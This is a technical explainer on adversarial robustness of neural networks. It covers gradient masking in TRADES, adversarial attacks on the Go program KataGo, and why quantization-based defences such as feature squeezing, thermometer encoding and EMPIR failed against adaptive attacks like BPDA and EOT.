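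*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* responded with a better training attack. At each step, the attack computes a move for every distance limit and takes the one that raises the loss most. Scionis and colleagues' table includes a network trained this way, in the row for all three limits. It avoids the near-total failure of the L-infinity-trained networks under L1 attacks, but the ResNet-18 trained only against L2 attacks beats it in all three columns. This shows that a good training recipe and a well-chosen single attack can achieve at least as much as training against several attacks, but because the ResNet-18 is newer, the comparison does not show that training against several is useless.

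Talluri describes two later projects by Dai and colleagues. MultiRobustBench (2023) tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under its worst attack, each model was less accurate than random guessing, even if its average accuracy had improved. Continual robust training (2025) adds new attacks to a network's training over time, with an extra penalty on the network's scores to help preserve its resistance to earlier attacks. The method helped preserve this resistance in experiments with more than 100 combinations of attacks, but it does not guarantee resistance to kinds of attack not yet included in training.

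### Gradient masking in TRADES

Even when the attacker keeps to the trained budget, a network may be less robust than its test scores suggest. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that resist PGD but not other attacks. Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings, apart from the random seed, had these accuracies:

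| | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose the masked network, although it is about half as robust. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reveals the masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack.

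By this test, seven of ten runs with these settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1) were masked. All ten were masked with β = 1, and none with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made masking more likely. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs with β = 1 and none with β = 3 or 6. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of TRADES's reported CIFAR-10 gains, and the leading results were also measured with AutoAttack.

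The likely cause is the KL term in the TRADES loss. As in one-step training, the network can lower its loss without becoming robust. It does this by making the loss surface so jagged that the training attack cannot find a harmful change. In one masked run, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, so the perturbations were sometimes helping the network.

Li and colleagues also monitored a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped:

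FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

The gradient at the attacked image x′ is g. Suppose an image has one pixel, the gradient is 5 and ε is 8/255. If PGD has moved the pixel to the limit in the direction of the gradient, both terms equal 0.157 and FOSC is zero. If the pixel is at the opposite limit, FOSC is 0.314, so the attack has clearly stopped where the loss could still be increased. A sharp rise in FOSC during training therefore indicates a jagged loss. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it would miss masking caused by a completely flat loss.

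Some masked runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues try to trigger such an update. Whenever FOSC passes a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they never select a network whose FOSC is too high. With the same seeds that had produced masked networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as the 20.09% of normal runs. It lowered PGD accuracy from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected if the extra PGD accuracy was false.

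### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Masked TRADES networks fail under AutoAttack, but a network that withstands AutoAttack may still have undiscovered weaknesses. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their largest attack set on 13 networks that they had not used to design it. At the standard budgets, their set lowered L2 robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their set. On average, their set was also stronger by 0.6 points under L1, but AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points under L-infinity.

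Talluri also describes an attack called Margin Decomposition, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest, which pulls the attack in a poor direction. Neither result suggests that the leading L-infinity scores are badly wrong.

### New attackers against a hardened Go program

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that newly trained attackers defeated every defence the team tried in the board game Go. Go should be a favourable setting for adversarial training, because the best programs play far better than people and the rules define everything an attacker may do, so no attack falls outside the threat model.

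They studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Testers measure the search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. Earlier, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had trained an adversary, itself a Go program, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights or gradients. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then to capture the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

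KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from hand-made cyclic positions. The new version resisted the original adversary well. But after further training against hardened versions, the adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. They found a new weakness, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the latest cyclic attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network.

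In each of the nine rounds of their second defence, the network learned to beat the latest adversary, which then trained further to beat the hardened network. About 18% of the network's games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. The final network beat all the previous adversaries but lost to the last one in the series. It also lost to a new adversary that started from an early version of the original attack and had never played against the intermediate networks.

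The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's main developer had suggested that this design might have caused it to learn a local rule that failed on large rings. The transformer played at a top human level with enough search, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

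The table gives the results for new attackers. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute that led the study.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
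| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Adversarial training did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round network almost always lost when that network searched more deeply. But training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, and training the gift attacker took about 6% of the computation used to train its victim.

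Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but a person who understands the trick can defend against all of them. The networks seem to have learned only particular versions of it. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can teach a network to resist its training examples without teaching it the general idea behind them.

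Later evidence suggests that the weakness remains. According to Tseng and colleagues, the network from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which combines convolutions with a transformer, is more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026) reported that Ke Jie, a former world champion, had said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing strange, messy moves, even when the program started with a nine-stone advantage. His claim is anecdotal, but Tseng and colleagues also report that a human expert could reproduce several of their attacks.

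More adversarial training might still solve the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that the attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a hardened network, so attacks could eventually require too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues found that finding new attacks takes far more computation than defending against known ones. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the defended program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

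## What does quantization do to an adversarial perturbation?

Quantization rounds each number to the nearest of a few levels. If an attacker's change leaves a number closest to the same level as before, rounding removes the change. If the change pushes the number past the point where rounding switches levels, rounding makes the change larger. For evenly spread values, these two effects cancel out on average. Quantization therefore reduces a perturbation only when most values lie well away from the switching points.

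Quantizing a network from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021).

### Scale, round and clip

The most common scheme, uniform quantization, spaces its levels equally. It turns a number x into a whole number q, and q back into an approximation x̂:

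q = clip( round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1 )

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, and b is the bit width. Clipping replaces any result outside the range with the nearest limit. The zero-point z is a whole number that shifts the range, for example to include negative values, and ensures that zero is represented exactly.

Suppose a layer's outputs should lie between 0 and 6, and b is 3. The eight levels have seven gaps between them, so s = 6/7 ≈ 0.857, and z can be 0. An output of 2.5 becomes q = 3, which represents 2.571. An output of 7.5 would become 9, but clipping reduces it to 7, which represents 6. The first error comes from rounding and is at most half a step, or 0.429, while the second comes from clipping and has no upper limit. Widening the range to 12 would avoid clipping here but double the step and the largest rounding error.

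### Inputs, weights and activations

Input quantization reduces the number of colours in an image before the network processes it. Ordinary image files use 8 bits per colour value, but their levels are only 1/255 apart, which is much too fine to block a change of 8/255. Weight quantization rounds the network's stored parameters, and activation quantization rounds the values each layer passes to the next.

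The perturbation travels through the inputs and activations, so only rounding those can remove it. Rounding the weights changes how the network responds to the perturbation, often very little. For example, the linear classifier from earlier has 784 weights of size 0.05, and an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers its score by 3.92. If 8 bits cover weights from −0.5 to 0.5, the levels are 0.0039 apart, so rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002. An attack on the rounded classifier then lowers the score by between 3.77 and 4.07.

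Coarser weights can do more damage. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) takes the difference between a layer's rounded and original weights, treats it as a separate layer, and calculates the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. The paper considers a factor above 1 a large error, which later layers may amplify further.

Developers can quantize a network after training or during it. Post-training quantization needs little or no data, and Nagel and colleagues say that at 8 bits it usually keeps accuracy close to the original. With fewer bits, developers often need quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the weights can adjust. Activations are especially hard to quantize because they change with every input. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware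 Training* that a few extreme activations in transformers can stretch the range so far that most values are rounded to a small number of levels.

### The straight-through gradient

The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so a single zero makes the gradient zero for everything that came before it. This hinders simple gradient attacks and also prevents a network with rounding from learning by ordinary gradient descent.

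Quantization-aware training gets around this with the straight-through gradient. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass treats rounding as if it had done nothing:

∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂x̂ if x is within the clipping range, and 0 otherwise

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named the method the straight-through estimator. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron, a simple classifier from the 1950s.

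Training also keeps a full-precision copy of each weight. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart, the stored weight is 0.34, and each update subtracts 0.02. The network computes with 0.3 at first. After five updates the stored weight is 0.24, and the network switches to 0.2. If training kept only the rounded weight, the first update would give 0.28, which rounds back to 0.3, and the weight would never move.

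The straight-through gradient is not the real gradient of the loss, so following it may not reduce the loss. Yin and colleagues proved that it does, on average, move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss in a simple two-layer network with activations of 0 or 1 and normally distributed inputs. Their proof requires the backward pass to block the gradient for negative values. Letting every gradient through can make training unstable near some minima. In their CIFAR-10 experiments on deeper networks, blocking the gradient at both ends of the range, as the rule above does, worked best. Even so, *StableQAT* (2026) reports that the mismatch between rounding and its straight-through approximation makes updates biased and unstable, especially at very low bit widths.

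An attacker who knows about the rounding can use the same substitution to compute a gradient for the image, so the flatness of the rounding function is not much of an obstacle.

### A pixel at three bits

Rounding a colour value between 0 and 255 to 3 bits leaves eight levels, 255/7 = 36.4 apart. Two of them are 72.9 and 109.3, and rounding switches between these at 91.1. An attacker who lowers two nearby pixels by 8 gets very different results:

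| Original pixel | Rounded | Altered pixel | Rounded | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109.3 | 92 | 109.3 | 0 |
| 95 | 109.3 | 87 | 72.9 | −36.4 |

If pixels lie evenly between the switching points, a change of 8 moves 8/36.4 = 22% of them across one and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is 0.22 × 36.4 = 8, the same as without rounding. This average does not depend on the bit width. With 1 bit, only 3% of pixels would cross, but each would change by 255.

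A linear classifier adds up thousands of such changes, so the effect on its score depends mainly on their average. In the 784-pixel example, 3-bit levels are 0.143 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.1 moves 70% of the pixels to another level. The score still falls by 3.92 on average. If the pixels' positions between levels are independent, the standard deviation from image to image is only about 0.09, so an image with a score of 2 is still almost certain to fall below zero and be misclassified.

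Rounding can make the attacker's work easier. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 95 needs to fall by only 4 to reach the next level, while changing a pixel at 100 has no effect. The pixels that can cross are on average 4 steps from their switching point. An attacker who changes only those pixels, each by just enough, gets the same effect with about a ninth of the total change. This helps under an L1 limit but not under an L-infinity limit.

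### Why thresholds work on MNIST

The averaging argument fails when pixel values are not evenly spread. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. With two levels, the threshold is 0.5, so an attacker who changes a black or white pixel by 0.3 cannot move it to the other level. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, calculated that in the median MNIST image an attacker could move only 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level.

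They added input rounding to existing networks and attacked them with PGD, using a smooth stand-in for the rounding when computing gradients:

| Dataset | Training | Budget | Levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 99.17% → 98.76% | 0.00% → 75.39% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.40% → 98.18% | 92.72% → 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.1 | 2 | 91.18% → 77.18% | 0.00% → 38.07% |
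| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 2 | 86.26% → 82.68% | 71.53% → 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2/255 | 8 | 95.01% → 83.66% | 4.20% → 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8/255 | 8 | 87.25% → 86.51% | 45.50% → 46.80% |

On CIFAR-10, rounding the input images lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 11 points and raised its robust accuracy by 5 points, measured at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Retraining the network on rounded images helped more, giving 92.27% clean and 28.13% robust accuracy. Retraining made almost no difference to the adversarially trained network.

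Chen and colleagues also tried fitting the levels to the data by choosing common colours that were some distance apart. With 300 colours, the two CIFAR-10 networks reached 7.60% and 46.90% robust accuracy without retraining, so the choice of colours was not the main problem. CIFAR-10 colours do not form separate clusters, so spacing the levels widely enough that a perturbation cannot easily cross between them also destroys detail in the picture.

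Part of the gain on MNIST is provable. When only a few pixels can cross the threshold, a program can check that no combination of crossings changes the network's prediction. On what appears to be the adversarially trained network, Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of test images at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3 they certified 4.31%, mainly because nearly all images had too many combinations to check. The two MNIST scores in the table are therefore only upper bounds.

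The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned, described earlier, have the form

max(0, αx − β)

Each function outputs zero until the pixel x is bright enough. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and ε = 0.3, for example, any pixel darker than 0.1 gives zero before and after the attack. Changes above the threshold still get through, so the function is flat on only one side, whereas two-level rounding is flat on both. That may be why the thresholds Mądry and colleagues built in by hand failed completely while Chen and colleagues' rounding seemed to work. But the flatter function is also harder to attack with gradients, so weaker attacks may explain some of the difference.

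Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested the role of pixel values more directly by pushing the colour values of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 and 1, then training and attacking networks on the new images. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed about the same up to a fairly strong setting. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring MNIST digits to create more grey pixels lowered robustness. A training method with provable guarantees limited robust error to 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST, compared with 37.70% on the original.

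The CIFAR-10 result does not provide a usable defence, because the attacker changed the images after the colour conversion, whereas a real attacker would change the original photograph. At the setting that gave 79.7%, the conversion turns a mid-grey value of 0.515 into 0.82. If the attacker first lowers that value by 8/255, to 0.484, the conversion turns it into 0.17. The conversion therefore enlarges a change of 0.03 to one of 0.65, much as rounding does near a switching point.

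### How errors grow through the layers

Activation quantization rounds again at every layer, by which time the perturbation may have grown. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured this growth as the relative distance between a layer's outputs for a clean image (A) and an attacked one (A′):

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Lin and colleagues tested 128 CIFAR-10 images on a WideResNet, rounding the first layer's outputs to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance between clean and adversarial outputs when the perturbation budget was small but increased it when the budget was above 3/255. In VGG-16, another convolutional network, the distance grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. They call this error amplification. In their account, a perturbation that is at first small enough for rounding to remove grows until rounding increases it further.

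The pixel example helps to explain the increase. This distance is calculated from the squares of the changes, so one change of 36.4 counts for more than several of 8. With evenly spread values, the root-mean-square change rises from 8 to √(0.22 × 36.4²) = 17.1, although the average stays at 8. By the same arithmetic, the relative increase should be even larger for very small changes, but Lin and colleagues did not find this. Real activations are probably not evenly spread. Many are exactly zero, and rounding removes a small change to one of those.

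Error amplification could plausibly make quantized networks less robust, but a longer perturbation does not necessarily do more harm. In the linear example, rounding also lengthens the perturbation but does not lower the score any further on average. Much of the added length acts like random noise, which networks tolerate far better than changes that all push the score in the same direction.

### Defensive Quantization

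Lin and colleagues tried to stop the growth by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers' weight matrices W, and I is the identity matrix. If WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves the length of every vector unchanged, including the difference between a clean and an attacked input. A layer that scales one direction by 1.5 and another by 0.8 has 2.25 and 0.64 on the diagonal of WᵀW. Subtracting I leaves 1.25 and −0.36, so the penalty before weighting is 1.25² + (−0.36)² = 1.69, nearly all of it from the stretched direction. Even small stretches matter because they multiply across layers, and sixteen layers that each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2 enlarge it about 18 times.

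The penalty does not guarantee that differences stay small. It leaves out batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs and can enlarge the differences again. It also cannot prevent rounding from turning a tiny change into a full step at a switching point.

Lin and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with activations of 1 to 5 bits and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. The results with the penalty use β = 0.001:

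| Bits per activation | Clean, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, every quantized network was at least 9.1 points less accurate under attack than the full-precision one. The 5-bit network is the most worrying case, because its clean accuracy does not show the problem. With the penalty, the quantized networks did better than the full-precision one, but by at most 2.7 points. The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, so most of the defence in Defensive Quantization comes from the penalty.

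The penalty also greatly improved clean accuracy at low bit widths, but this benefit may depend on the network. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) tested the penalty with both weights and activations quantized and found that it improved results for a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 but not in any of the ResNet-18 experiments.

FGSM is a weak attack, so Lin and colleagues also used PGD and transferred attacks from a separately trained VGG-16. They combined the method with adversarial training too, using either PGD or R+FGSM, a single step after a random start. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002 for Defensive Quantization (DQ):

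| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial, R+FGSM | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 91% |
| Adversarial, R+FGSM + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 92% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial, PGD + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization has 53% accuracy under FGSM but only 4% under a PGD attack of just ten steps of 1/255. Lin and colleagues say their method consistently improves resistance to black-box attacks, but the ordinary network's accuracy under transferred PGD fell from 64% to 50%. The gains of six or seven points under PGD with adversarial training are more promising, but the comparison changes both the penalty and the bit width, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the rounding contributed.

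## Why did quantization defences look stronger than they were?

Many quantization defences looked strong because researchers tested them with gradient attacks that the rounding had disabled. Once other researchers adapted the attacks, most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

### How quantization blocks a gradient attack

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in and leaves the image at its random starting point.

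Very large scores can also stop an attack, even in a network that does not round its inputs. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score leads by 5 points, 1 − p is 0.0067. With a lead of 20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and with a lead of 110 it is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. An L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can still work when the gradients are very small, but not when they are zero.

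### BPDA: a stand-in for the rounding

Athalye and colleagues introduced a general remedy for rounding, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network, rounding included, to compute the loss. On the way back, the attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. For input rounding, the simplest choice is the identity function, since a rounded image is close to the original:

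1. Round the current image and run the network on it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
3. Apply that gradient, unchanged, to the unrounded image.
4. Take a PGD step and repeat.

This is the straight-through gradient from quantization-aware training, applied to the image instead of the weights. In the 784-pixel linear example, it gives each pixel a gradient proportional to its weight, as if there were no rounding, so the attacker can still find the worst-case perturbation.

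BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly wrong on a deep network. Keeping the real rounding on the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

### EOT: averaging over randomness

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, for example by switching the network's precision at random. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had developed with other colleagues in 2017, averages the gradient over many random draws:

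gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(fᵣ(x), y)

Here fᵣ is the network with one random choice r, and the sum covers n independent draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 for half of the choices and −1 for the rest. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but the average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Attackers can combine EOT with BPDA when a defence both rounds and randomizes.

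### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed simplifying an image before classifying it. One of their "squeezers" reduces the bit depth of each colour value by ordinary rounding. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They attacked 100 images per dataset without telling the attacker about the squeezing, and rounding restored many of the correct labels:

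| Attack | MNIST, no rounding | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, no rounding | CIFAR-10, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 99.33% | 94.84% | 93.11% |
| FGSM | 54% | 92% | 15% | 21% |
| Iterated FGSM | 9% | 87% | 8% | 29% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0% | 83% | 0% | 84% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest input change that produces a chosen wrong label. Rounding often undid the L-infinity and L2 versions but did little against large changes to a few pixels, or against plain FGSM on CIFAR-10.

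Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence by itself. They pointed out that an attacker facing 1-bit rounding could build an image entirely from pixels of 0.49 and 0.51. It would look uniformly grey to a person, but rounding could turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted.

Their actual proposal was a detector. It runs the network on the original image and on several squeezed versions. For each squeezed version, it adds up the differences between its class probabilities and those of the original. The total is 0 if the two outputs agree completely and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. The detector rejects the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold, chosen so that it rejects no more than about 5% of ordinary images. It caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet.

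Rounding contributed little to the CIFAR-10 result. A detector using only 5-bit rounding caught 30.9% of the adversarial examples, while one using only the median filter caught 83.6%. Adding rounding and a third squeezer to the filter raised detection by less than one percentage point. The combined detector caught only about a fifth of the successful FGSM examples.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked both the rounding and the detector with full knowledge of how they worked. Their method, even simpler than BPDA, was to run a standard optimizer on the network without the rounding and check after every step whether the rounded version of the current image was misclassified. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful change. To beat the detector, they used gradients from the network with and without the median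 filter, and accepted only images whose detection score was below the threshold.

The attack succeeded on every image they tried in the settings below. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with rounding and a median filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

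Rounding did force the attacker to make larger changes, though on CIFAR-10 they were still too small to notice. The benefit there is probably smaller than the table suggests. An image that gets past the detector must produce nearly the same output with and without rounding, so it should usually fool the rounded network too. The detector attack needed a change of only 0.601, so the figure of 0.945 for rounding alone mostly reflects an inefficient search. The detector even scored the adversarial CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious on average than ordinary photographs (0.168 against 0.225).

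An attacker may not need to know about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, and the changes to the images were still hard to see. The high detection rates therefore depended partly on the settings of the original attacks.

Bit-depth reduction did no better on larger images. Another team had proposed it as one of five image transformations for defending ImageNet classifiers, and the best of the five kept over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues got around the rounding with BPDA, treating it as the identity function when computing gradients. Using attacks suited to each transformation, they reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five.

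### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018) proposed thermometer encoding to stop networks from responding to pixels in a nearly linear way. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, each showing whether the value is above a certain level. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Lowering the value to 0.63 leaves the code unchanged, but lowering it to 0.59 turns the sixth digit into a zero. The encoding keeps no more information than rounding does, but the network can give each level its own weight, so its response no longer has to rise or fall steadily with brightness.

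Ordinary PGD cannot take small steps when inputs are encoded as ones and zeros. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack for encoded inputs and used it for adversarial training. At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, they reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training.

In their own tests, the white-box attack was weaker than a transferred one, which is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. The white-box attack left the encoded network's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

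Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA, replacing each digit's sudden jump with a ramp on the backward pass. The ramp is zero below the digit's level and rises steadily above it, so the gradient shows which way to move the pixel. The attack cut accuracy from 50% to 0% in the model without adversarial training, and half the allowed perturbation was enough to cut it to 1%. It cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 80% to 30%.

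The second result is worse than it looks, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy in the same study without any encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network trained with it learned to resist only a weak attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common problem. Many papers combine adversarial training with a new defence and report an improvement, when the combination is less robust than adversarial training alone.

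### EMPIR: a vote among precisions

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) built on reports that low-precision networks were harder to fool but less accurate on clean images. It combined one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and took a majority vote. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks used 2-bit activations, with 4-bit weights in one and 2-bit weights in the other. Because low-precision networks need less computation and memory, the two extra networks added less than 25% to each.

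On CIFAR-10, they allowed the bounded attacks a budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual one:

| Attack | One full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| Iterated FGSM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |

Sen and colleagues emphasized the average gain of 15.2 points, but more than half of it came from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gain under PGD was less than three points. PGD also left the undefended network with 10.69% accuracy at such a large budget, which is suspicious because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks normally fall to zero at less than a third of that budget.

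The attacks also computed the ensemble's gradient in an odd way. A majority vote has no gradient of its own, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the networks that had voted for the winning class. This can leave out one of the three networks at each step, and the networks included can change as the image changes.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, using a stand-in gradient for the rounding. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, compared with 13.5% in the original tests, which used a larger budget of 0.1.

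The attack's designers knew that their loss was imperfect, because it averaged the networks' probabilities while the ensemble decided by majority vote. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, while the third is certain of the correct class. The average still favours the correct class, at 0.6, even though two of the three networks have voted for the wrong one. An attacker using this average may waste effort on the third network, whose vote no longer affects the result. The attack worked so well anyway that they saw no need to improve it.

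Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, including EMPIR, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had tried some form of adaptive attack, but those attacks were usually poorly designed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks must be tailored to each defence and cannot be automated. AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. On the 2025 benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, one agent broke 13% of real defences and another, using a stronger model, broke 21%. Current agents can probably break more.

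### Binary networks

A binary network restricts each weight to −1 or 1, and sometimes its activations too. Earlier studies disagreed about how robust such networks are. One found that networks with binary weights resisted gradient attacks, while the Defensive Quantization paper found that quantizing activations made networks easier to fool.

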